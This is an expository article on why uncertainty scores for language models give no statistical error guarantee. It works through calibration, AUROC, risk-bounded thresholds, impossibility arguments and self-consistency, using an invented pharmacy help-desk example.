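# Why Uncertainty Scores for Language Models Carry No Statistical Guarantee, and What a Guarantee Must Assume

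## What a guarantee states and what a confidence score states

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how far to rely on a prediction. For large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, the prediction is usually an answer in words and the estimate is usually a single number. Developers use the number to decide which answers to show, which to send to a person for checking and which to withhold. Other work aims to prove that the share of wrong answers stays below a level the user chose in advance. The same paper often contains both the number and the proof, and it is easy to mistake a good number for a proof.

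Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a help desk where a language model answers short factual questions from customers and staff, such as how long opened eye drops keep or whether a tablet contains lactose. The desk can also decline to answer and pass the question to a pharmacist. A pharmacist also acts as the grader, who decides whether an answer counts as correct. The figures for this desk are invented.

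The model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before the draw, a setting called temperature concentrates the probabilities on the likeliest tokens or spreads them more evenly. Because the draw is random, the desk can ask about the same eye drops twice and get "four weeks" once and "three months" the next time. Unless a developer adds a search step, this process doesn't check the answer against a drug reference.

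A model's sentence is fluent whether it is true or false, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a statistical reason in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen it often enough can only produce a plausible date. In their simplified setting, a model trained only to predict the next word has an error rate at least roughly equal to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The shelf life of a rarely prescribed product is probably more like a stranger's birthday than a capital city, which the training text mentions often.

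Later training removes many of these errors, but most popular tests reward guessing because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declines often and makes far fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different expansion that was specific but wrong.

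### Ranking answers and putting a probability on them

An uncertainty score is a number that someone computes for an answer without knowing whether the answer is correct, and that should run higher or lower when the answer is more likely wrong. (Papers differ on the direction; here a high score means a more trustworthy answer.) A heuristic method is a way of computing such a score that comes with no proven bound on error. The word describes the method and is no reproach. Three families of heuristic method matter most for language models:

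- Agreement methods ask the model the same question several times and score an answer by how many of the repeats match it.
- Stated-confidence methods ask the model to report, in words or as a percentage, how sure it is.
- Disagreement methods put the question to several models and lower the score when their answers diverge.

Discrimination is a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as $P(S_+ > S_-)$, where $S_+$ is the score of a correct answer and $S_-$ that of a wrong one; ties count half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

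A score is calibrated if it matches observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. Calibration is always relative to a stated population of questions and may fail for another.

Suppose the desk answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its base risk, the error rate when it answers everything (written $\mu$), is then 20%. Three different scores for those same 100 answers might look like this:

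| Score | Value | Answers with that value | Correct among them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.99 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| | 0.95 | 20 | 0 | |
| Constant | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 0.79 |
| | 0.60 | 30 | 18 | |
| | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | |

The inflated score ranks perfectly, but anyone who reads its 0.95 as "right 19 times in 20" will give out twenty wrong answers in a row. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which questions to pass to the pharmacist. The graded score is calibrated and ranks fairly well. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* with two answers, one wrong and one right. If both score 0.5, the scores are calibrated but do not rank the answers. If the wrong one scores 0.9 and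 the right one 0.99, the ranking is correct but the scores are far too high.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score turns a 0.9 into a 0.81 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of answers can take only a few values. The choice is sensible for comparing scores, but the resulting figure contains no information about how many answers are wrong.

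AUROC is blind to the base risk too. Imagine a harder month at the desk, with 80 right answers as before but 80 wrong ones instead of 20, and suppose that the graded score treats right answers and wrong answers just as it did:

| Value | Ordinary month: right / wrong | Share wrong | Hard month: right / wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 57 / 3 | 5% | 57 / 12 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 18 / 12 | 40% | 18 / 48 | 73% |
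| 0.50 | 5 / 5 | 50% | 5 / 20 | 80% |

The AUROC is 0.79 in both months, but the error rate among the top-scored answers has more than tripled, and the score is no longer calibrated.

Real scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compares scoring methods on questions about medical images. A score based on the model's probability for its answer label was among the best at ranking on 11 of 12 models, but among the worst calibrated on several of those models. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, average confidence was about 81%, but about 80% of the answers were wrong under the strict test of an exact match with the reference answer. The share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's main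 answer still ranked answers fairly well on that dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.8.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of the opposite failure, a correct average with poor sorting. The researchers trained small models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One trained version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, meaning at least one of five attempts was right. Only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, while choosing to solve every problem would have been correct 81.8% of the time.

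### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proven statement that, under stated assumptions and with a stated source of randomness, an error measure stays below a chosen level. It applies to a rule for using a score, and the score itself can be crude. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, observe that a threshold on a heuristic score gives no statistical guarantee about the answers that pass it. They instead choose the threshold using a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples held out for that purpose. Despite its name, a calibration set need not produce a calibrated score. Their method belongs to the risk-bounded family, which uses labelled examples to turn any score into a rule with a proven limit on some error. The family also includes conformal prediction, which returns sets of answers, and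 *COIN* (2025), which returns a single answer or abstains.

A guarantee is meaningful only if several things are specified, starting with how the error rate is defined. If the desk answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 18 wrong, the error rate is 3% of the answers given (the selective risk) but 1.8% of all the questions. A customer who has just read an answer cares about the 3%.

A guarantee also involves two levels that users often confuse. The target risk, $\alpha$, is the error level that the user is willing to accept. The failure probability, $\delta$, is the chance, over the draw of the calibration set, that the bound does not hold. For the desk, let both be 5%, although they need not be equal.

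Written out in full, a guarantee for the help desk could read:

> Suppose the desk draws 1,000 questions at random from those it receives, the model answers them all, and a pharmacist marks each answer right or wrong. Before looking at the marks, the desk fixes the rule "answer only when the score is at least 0.9". It then computes a 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate among the answers that pass, and switches the rule on only if that limit is 5% or less. If the rule's true error rate among answers given exceeds 5%, the probability that the desk switches it on is at most 5%. This holds if the 1,000 questions and the future questions are independent draws from one distribution, and the model, its settings, the score and the standard of marking stay the same.

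Say that 600 answers pass and 18 of them are wrong, an observed rate of 3%. The observed rate alone will not do, because another 1,000 questions would have given a different count. The Clopper–Pearson method, one of two that Dong and Shinnou use, looks for the error rate at which a count of 18 or fewer out of 600 would turn up only 5% of the time. That rate is about 4.4%, so the rule goes live. Their alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted answers $n$ and on $\delta$:

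$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{1200}} \approx 0.05$$

This gives a limit of 8%, so the desk would have to keep the rule switched off. Both limits are valid, but the Hoeffding limit is looser here. The desk should pick its method before seeing the marks.

The 5% failure probability refers to the draw of the 1,000 questions. If many pharmacy chains followed the recipe, each with its own sample, up to about one in twenty could switch on a rule that breaks the target, and those chains would see nothing odd in their labelled data. *TECP* (Xu and Lu, 2025) instead aims for a set of answers that contains a correct one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. That probability is taken over both the calibration set and the new question, so there is no separate $\delta$. The method also keeps only questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct, so the coverage applies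 to that easier population, and a pharmacist could not know in advance whether a new question belongs to it.

Dong and Shinnou state their result under exchangeability, the condition that the calibration examples and the new one could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Their proof, however, assumes the examples are independent draws, a stronger condition, and relies on that independence to derive the binomial distribution behind the 4.4% above. The difference could matter for the desk if, say, one product recall produced a hundred near-identical questions in the labelled sample.

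The 5% is an average over all the answers given (a marginal guarantee). It does not apply to the particular customer who asks about eye drops, and answers about doses for infants could be wrong much more often.

The guarantee holds even when the score is useless. With the constant score, the desk can only answer everything or nothing. Since its base risk is 20% and its target is 5%, a valid procedure will nearly always result in it answering nothing. Discrimination therefore still matters to anyone who wants to meet a bound and still answer questions.

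### When a benchmark result becomes a bound

A benchmark result describes a model's performance on one test set. Suppose the desk tries its model on twenty questions and all twenty answers are right. A model that errs on 13.9% of questions would also get all twenty right about one time in twenty, since $0.861^{20} \approx 0.05$. The 95% upper limit on the model's error rate is therefore 13.9%, provided the twenty questions were drawn at random from those the desk will face. If a developer had written the questions or taken them from a pharmacy exam, the result would give no upper limit on the error rate at the desk.

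Older results on medicines show how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* reviews studies in which one team measured an accuracy of 83.77% for ChatGPT-4 on drug dosage recommendations, and another found 50% for ChatGPT on the kind of inquiry that a drug information centre handles. Newer models have replaced these, so the figures are out of date. But even when the models were current, neither figure estimated their accuracy for another service with its own mix of questions.

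A confidence interval describes uncertainty only about the quantity it is computed for. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, ranking 200 cases by the probability of a violation finding, reached an AUROC of 0.851, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.90. A word-frequency baseline scored 0.831 with an overlapping interval, so the sample gives little reason to prefer GPT-5.5. These intervals apply only to how well each method ranks cases. The sample was also balanced between the two outcomes, so an error rate measured on it may not carry over to a natural stream of cases, however many cases the researchers added.

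In Kotte's experiments, heuristic thresholds for declining, set without a bound, broke the user's risk target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. That is about what a guarantee with $\delta = 10\%$ would permit, but Kotte learned the figure only by checking against labels afterwards, and it gives a user with a new dataset no reason to expect the same. Among the thresholds that passed a Hoeffding bound at $\delta = 10\%$, 1 of 261 broke the target, and Kotte gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 2.1% for that rate. This limit is probably too precise, because the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent trials and the 261 results pool five random splits of the same datasets.

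## Why model outputs alone cannot bound the error rate

The help desk's guarantee rests on 1,000 answers that a pharmacist has marked. Marking is slow, whereas software can score every answer as it goes out. It would be convenient to read a limit on the error rate off the scores and skip the marking. Without a further assumption this is impossible, for the following reason:

1. A score is a function of the question, the model and the model's random draws, and so is the answer.
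2. Two worlds can agree on all of these and differ in the true answers.
3. The scores are then identical in the two worlds, while the error rate can be low in one and 100% in the other.
4. So if a limit on the error rate uses only the scores and holds in every world, it is the trivial limit of 100%.

### One set of scores, two answer keys

Suppose the desk asks the model each of five questions ten times, reports the most common answer to each, and scores that answer by the share of the ten responses that match it. Suppose also that a rerun would produce the same most common answers. The table shows invented results alongside two possible answer keys, also invented.

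| Question | Answer given | Score | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do the eye drops keep once open? | Four weeks | 1.0 | Four weeks | Two weeks |
| Does the tablet contain lactose? | No | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Does the syrup need a fridge? | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Is it safe to open the capsule? | No | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| How long does the cream keep once open? | Three months | 0.4 | Six months | Six months |
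| **Wrong answers** | | | **1 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

In the world of key B, the manufacturers changed four of the products after the developer collected the training text. The model learned from the same text in both worlds, so its weights, answers and scores are the same.

Under key A the score looks excellent, since the only wrong answer has the lowest value. Under key B all five answers are wrong, including the one on which all ten repeats agreed. If the desk answers only at 0.9 or above, it gives three answers, and its error rate is 0% under key A and 100% under key B. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because under key B the desk can avoid a 100% error rate only by answering nothing.

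Even the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, depends on the answer key. It is 1 under key A, but it would be 0 under a third key on which "three months" is right for the cream and the other four answers are wrong.

Allowing a failure probability $\delta$ barely changes the conclusion. If we extend key B so that every answer the model gives to any question the desk might receive is wrong, a valid limit must equal 100% with probability at least $1-\delta$. The scores have the same distribution under key A, so the limit must also equal 100% with probability at least $1-\delta$ under that key. With $\delta$ at 5%, a useless procedure could satisfy the definition by ignoring the scores and returning a limit of 0% at random one time in twenty and 100% otherwise.

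Outputs can still reveal that something is wrong. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 list the shapes in a crowded picture and state how many there were of each kind. In one response the list had 173 entries but the stated counts added up to 188, so at least one of the two must be wrong, whatever the picture shows. Similar reasoning applies to the desk's fifty repeats. If each question has only one right answer, at most 10 + 9 + 9 + 7 + 4 = 39 of the fifty are right, so at least 22% are wrong under any answer key. This is a lower bound on the error rate, but the desk needs an upper bound. Shi and colleagues prove that outputs alone cannot in general certify which of several reports is more accurate, because two different scenes can produce the same outputs. Statisticians call this a two-point argument.

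### What the published proofs assume

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, applies the two-point argument to calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Suppose the desk's scores are calibrated in one world and every answer is wrong in another. The five scores above average 0.78, so the calibration error is 0 in the first world and 0.78 in the second. An estimator that uses no labels returns the same figure in both, so it must be off by at least 0.39 in one of them. Wang gives a worst-case error of one half, which requires confidence very close to 0 or 1, but the reasoning works for any confidence above zero.

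The result applies both to agreement among repeated answers and to grading by a second language model without an answer key. More computation doesn't change it. Access to the model's weights helps only if it narrows the possible gaps between confidence and accuracy to a known family of curves, and someone has to justify that family. Scores can still be useful for sorting answers. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Wang found that accuracy rose with confidence in all three models tested.

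Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, use two worlds to prove something different, namely that a model cannot behave honestly in both. Their example is a question about what a certain Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. In one world the study exists and the honest response is its conclusion. In the other there is no such study and the honest response is to decline. Honesty here means giving the right response with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof takes a few lines:

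- The model sees only the question, so its response probabilities are the same in both worlds.
- Honesty requires a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ for the conclusion and at least $1-\varepsilon$ for declining.
- These are different responses, so their probabilities add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is 1.8.
- For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 the total exceeds 1, so no such model exists.

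The premise that the model sees only the question is narrow, because a model with a search tool could find the study in one world and not in the other. Mason and Anand remark that the impossibility result still holds with retrieval as long as the user sees only text, but their proof doesn't support this. When the search results differ, the response probabilities can differ too, and they concede that this is possible in principle for a model that reads retrieved documents. A separate theorem covers the training of such a model, but it assumes that the supervisor lacks the resources to check the doubtful answers.

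The proposed remedy is to show users how spread out the model's probabilities were at each token. In four small models, that signal ranked answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.757, although the ranking was reversed on citations. The signal cannot supply a bound by itself, because token probabilities are also determined by the question and the model, and so are the same under key A and key B.

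Retrieval shrinks the set of worlds that a bound has to cover. If the desk's model retrieves a page from a drug reference before answering, that page must also be the same in both worlds. If the page is out of date, it can be the same in both even though the correct answer differs. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, separates support from truth for this reason. Software can sometimes check support, meaning that a document entails the answer, but this check can pass a false answer or reject a correct one. A desk that relies on it assumes that the drug reference is right. That is probably much safer than assuming that the model is right, and a pharmacist can at least examine the assumption.

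#### Correct examples without false ones

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) show in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that even a large stock of true statements is usually not enough to rule out key B. In their setup, a world is a set of true statements, and the detector has a list of candidate worlds. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also look up whether a statement is true in any candidate world and whether the language model can produce it. After finitely many steps, it must settle on the correct verdict about whether the language model ever produces a falsehood. They prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could work out which world it is in, and older results in learning theory show that few collections of worlds allow that.

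Suppose a model can produce every statement on an endless list. In one possible world every statement is true, and in each of the others the statements are true up to some point and false afterwards. A detector given the first hundred statements cannot tell whether the rest are false. If it declares the model free of falsehoods, it is wrong in the world where they are, and no later example will correct it. If it never does, it is wrong in the world where every statement is true. If it changes its verdict whenever a new statement appears, an adversary who controls the order of the statements can keep it switching forever.

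Giving the detector false statements labelled as such removes the obstacle. It checks whether the model can produce each one and declares a hallucination at the first match. If the model can produce falsehoods, the detector finds one after finitely many steps, and otherwise it never declares a hallucination.

The pharmacy still cannot calculate an error rate from the theorem. Karbasi and colleagues assume a countable list of possible worlds, statements that are plainly true or false, perfect labels and a model that takes no prompts. Even then, the verdict is guaranteed to be correct only "in the limit", and the theorem does not specify how many labels that takes. A model also counts as hallucinating whether it errs once in a billion statements or every time. The result does establish that true examples alone are usually not enough to tell whether a model hallucinates, even with unlimited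 data and computing power.

#### Labels from last month

The desk may hold marked answers from one month but only unmarked questions from the next. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, study this situation for classifiers, models that choose one of a fixed set of labels. They prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can work out its accuracy on the new data only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and some assumption about what has changed together determine the probability that each label is right given the input.

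The paper illustrates this with two bell curves, but a simpler example is a set of 100 questions about whether tablets contain lactose. Suppose the model answers "yes" for every generic tablet and "no" for every branded one. In the month with labelled answers, 60 questions concern generics and 40 concern brands. In the next month, 84 concern generics and 16 concern brands, and nobody has checked the model's answers.

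| | Generics: with / without lactose | Brands: with / without lactose | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled month | 45 / 15 | 5 / 35 | 20 |
| Next month, if the share of generics that contain lactose is unchanged, and likewise for brands | 63 / 21 | 2 / 14 | 23 |
| Next month, if the share of lactose tablets that are generics is unchanged, and likewise for lactose-free tablets | 81 / 3 | 9 / 7 | 12 |

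Both assumptions are common in the literature and fit everything the desk can observe, but one implies that the error rate has risen to 23% and the other that it has fallen to 12%.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating accuracy on new examples. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled examples above it equals the accuracy on those examples, then use the share of new examples above the same threshold as the estimate. Across their image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues point out that, like any method, it must fail under some kinds of change.

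### Whether training rules out the second key

The weak point of the two-worlds argument is the claim that both worlds can share a model, because training depends on the facts. If the eye drops had always kept for two weeks, the training text would include leaflets and pharmacy websites with that figure, and the model would probably answer "two weeks". On this view, key B describes a world so unlikely that we can reasonably ignore it when bounding the error rate.

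For many facts this is right, and it explains why uncertainty scores work as well as they do. But to get a bound, the desk would have to assume something about how closely scores track correctness, such as "at least 95% of the answers that score 0.9 or more are correct". This may well hold, but it relates scores to truth, so the desk can check it only by having someone who knows the facts mark a sample of answers. Giving key B a small prior probability doesn't avoid the problem, because the resulting figure is only as good as the prior.

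For some facts, the two worlds also have identical training text. A product may change after the developer collects the text, or the text may never mention the product's shelf life. The rarely mentioned birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss are close to this case. The text can also be wrong. If most websites repeat the same mistake about a cream, the model may repeat it in ten out of ten answers.

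The measured strength of the connection varies a great deal. The models Kotte tested were far more confident than accurate on one set of factual questions, and Mason and Anand report models whose stated confidence was higher on fabrications than on correct answers. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Karpowicz cites a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that hallucinations become negligible given enough training data of sufficient quality, and one by Wu and colleagues that no learner can avoid them by relying on the training data alone. The desk can't tell from a model's answers whether its training data was good enough.

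A score described as "label-free" can still depend on labels for evidence that it works. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a score based on how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. Computing this score takes no labels, but the evidence that it tracks correctness comes from MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, which all have answer keys.

### Bounds computed from the training text

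One family of proven bounds for language models does work without marked answers. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it was fitted to. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first such bounds for large language models that were better than random guessing. They start from a standard inequality, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

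$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ on $m$ documents, $R(h)$ is its expected loss on new documents from the same source, and $\Delta$ is the range of the loss. $P(h)$ is the weight the researchers assign to each possible model before seeing the data. When $P(h)$ and $\Delta$ equal 1, the added term is the Hoeffding margin the desk used earlier. The extra $\ln(1/P(h))$ accounts for choosing the model using the same data. Models that compress into smaller files get more weight, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly the compressed size in bits times $\ln 2$.

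With documents as the unit, $m$ was so small that the bound was useful only for severely compressed models, which wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) therefore uses tokens as the unit, and its dataset has 1.2 trillion of them. The added term is roughly 6 percentage points for Meta's LLaMA2-7B, stored at two bits per weight, and about 20 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The upper bounds on the share of next tokens the model fails to predict are 47.5% for the smaller model and 58.26% for the larger one, so the larger model has the weaker guarantee. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) later tightened the bound on token-level loss.

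These guarantees are real, but they bound a different error. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the token-level bound covers fresh next tokens in contexts that already occur in the text, but not new contexts. A customer's question is usually a new context. The chat versions of LLaMA2, which a help desk would be more likely to use, have looser bounds.

The larger gap is between predicting the next token and being right about the facts. Token predictions are scored against the training text itself, so nobody has to mark them. If a leaflet in that text reads "four weeks", a model that predicts "four" has made no error, whatever is true of the drops, while one that predicts "a month" has. The training text is the same under key A and key B, so the bound on token-prediction error is also the same.

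Lotfi and colleagues found that, across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the quantity they bound had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. Better token prediction plausibly does generally bring more correct answers. But those accuracy figures came from benchmarks with answer keys, and a correlation across a few models of one family doesn't turn a 47.5% limit on next-token errors into a limit on wrong answers about eye drops.

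## Agreement among repeated answers

In the five-question table, the desk scored each answer by the share of ten replies that matched it. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of vote in 2022 to improve answers to reasoning problems, and called it self-consistency. The model works through a problem several times, and the software keeps the most common final answer. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, a score that also takes the less common answers into account. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

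The winning share and the semantic entropy each estimate a feature of the model's answer distribution, which is the probability of each distinct meaning when the model answers the same question repeatedly.

### From ten replies to a score

Suppose the desk wants to know how long a nasal spray keeps once open.

1. The software sends the same prompt $K = 10$ times, each time in a fresh session and at a temperature above zero.
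2. It groups the replies by meaning, because "four weeks" and "28 days" are different strings but the same answer. Usually a second language model does this, and puts two replies together if each implies the other.
3. It computes the share $p_k$ of the ten replies that fall in each group $k$.
4. It reports the largest share, or the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. The entropy is 0 when all ten replies agree and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ when all ten differ, so a low value is the better score.

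Say the replies are "Four weeks" (four times), "28 days" (twice), "Discard four weeks after opening" (once), "A month" (once) and "Three months" (twice). The result depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Group sizes | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.47 |
| By meaning, with "a month" on its own | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| By meaning, with "a month" counted as four weeks | 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

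The two scores can also differ in whether they distinguish one set of answers from another. If ten answers consist of two distinct answers given five times each, the largest share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If they consist of one answer given five times and five others given once each, the largest share is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.50.

The simplest version counts replies. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that weights each reply by the probability of its text under the model, rescaled so that the ten weights add up to one. "Discard four weeks after opening" would then probably count for little, since each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below one.

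Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At temperature zero all ten replies would normally match, so the desk could raise its agreement scores to 1.0 without getting any more answers right.

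### What ten matching replies prove

Agreement does support a real guarantee about the model. Suppose the first reply is "four weeks" and the desk fixes that as the answer to test. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives this meaning. The desk then draws ten further replies, independently and with the same prompt and settings, and all ten match. The chance of this is $p^{10}$, which is below 5% whenever

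$$p < 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74.$$

If ten further replies all match the first, we can state with 95% confidence that the model gives this answer with probability at least 0.74. The first reply is not counted because it determined which answer to test. With only ten replies in total, nine remain for the test, and the limit drops to 0.72 if all nine match. If eight of ten further replies match, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit of 0.49.

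The limit on $p$ rises to 0.97 after 100 further matching replies and 0.997 after 1,000, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. If the manufacturer has shortened the shelf life to two weeks, a thousand replies of "four weeks" show that the model almost always gives the wrong answer.

The 95% is also easy to misread when the desk runs this test on many questions, because it applies to all the questions tested, not just those on which all ten further replies match. Imagine 1,000 questions on which the first reply has a probability of exactly 0.70. All ten further replies will match on about 28 of them, because $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$, and the statement "at least 0.74" is false for all 28. The test makes no statement on the other questions, so every statement it makes is false, even though the false statements cover only 2.8% of the questions, which is within the 5% allowed.

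To get from $p$ to an error rate, the desk must assume something about how the model's probabilities relate to the truth. It would be enough to assume that, among the questions the desk receives, answers the model gives with probability $p$ are correct at least a fraction $p$ of the time. Even then, the 28 answers above might be right only 70% of the time, because the assumption applies to the true $p$ and not to the ten replies. Ma and colleagues note that entropy would measure uncertainty about the real world only if the training data matched the world perfectly and the model matched its training data perfectly. The desk's assumption is weaker than that, but it still needs support.

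### The consistency hypothesis

Much of the literature relies on a vaguer assumption, that correct replies tend to resemble one another. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) turns this assumption into three testable statements. Each concerns several replies to the same question, with the similarity between any two replies scored from 0 to 1.

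- **Sim-Correct:** a correct reply is more similar to the other correct replies than an incorrect reply is.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct replies are more similar to one another than incorrect replies are to one another.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct reply is more similar to all the other replies, right or wrong, than an incorrect reply is.

Only Sim-Any leads directly to a score, because the other two require someone to know which replies are correct.

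Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets: three for question answering, two for summarizing news and three for translating requests into database queries. For each item they drew 30 replies, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The average similarity was higher for correct replies than for incorrect ones for all three statements on all eight datasets, and the difference was largest for Sim-Correct.

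An average over a whole dataset is a weak test of a score that someone will apply to one question at a time, so the researchers also split each dataset into random groups of questions and tested whether the difference was significant within each group. For Sim-Any on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the share of groups that passed reached 60% only when the groups averaged about five or more questions. This result is probably too favorable, because the test treats the 435 pairs formed by thirty replies as independent, although each reply appears in 29 of them.

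Sim-Correct compares replies with the correct replies to the same question, so its test excludes the questions that matter most, those on which all thirty replies are wrong. The other two statements include these questions, but none of the three gives a figure for accuracy. Correct replies can be more alike on average even when a large share of the unanimous answers are wrong.

### Calibration as a by-product of training

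Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, study a condition strong enough to supply a probability. They take the most probable meaning in the answer distribution and call its probability $c$ the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated on a population of questions if

$$P(\text{top answer is correct} \mid c) = c$$

for every value of $c$ that occurs. In other words, $c$ is then a calibrated score.

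Their argument for why this might happen concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text and have had no further training as assistants. Such a model learns by minimising cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on some group of questions the semantic confidence is $c = 0.7$ but the top answer is right only a fraction $a = 0.6$ of the time. Now multiply the probability of every phrasing of the top answer by $e^t$ and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to one. The average loss changes by

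$$\Delta L(t) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^t) - a\,t.$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a = 0.1$. This slope is positive whenever the model is overconfident, so a slightly negative $t$ lowers the loss. The best $t$ brings the confidence down to exactly 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.02 per question. If $c$ equalled $a$, the slope would be zero and, because the curve is convex, no value of $t$ would lower the loss.

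The full argument has three steps, with different levels of support:

1. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this, along with a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.
2. Training a base model uses up every improvement that is easy to learn. This is an assumption. A theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports a simplified form of it.
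3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to end up at each answer. Here they prove something weaker: if such predictions are available at every point in the reply, a small additional circuit can carry out the adjustment. Whether training would find that circuit is left open.

One can check the condition in the third step without an answer key by training a small add-on to predict the model's own answers. The two-worlds argument still applies, because the answers enter through the training loss. The first step measures loss on the same question-and-answer pairs that are later used to judge correctness, and the second step assumes that the training text resembles those pairs. If the text contains an outdated shelf life for the spray, training calibrates the model to the outdated figure. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect models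 to behave differently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

More than 650 experiments tested the predictions on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with 50 replies per question at temperature 1. Two of the four datasets contain mathematics problems and two contain factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, although nobody had trained them to be. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as large ones.

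Two common practices break the pattern. One is instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the problem arises during direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage that trains a model to favour responses that judges preferred. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, still with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO.

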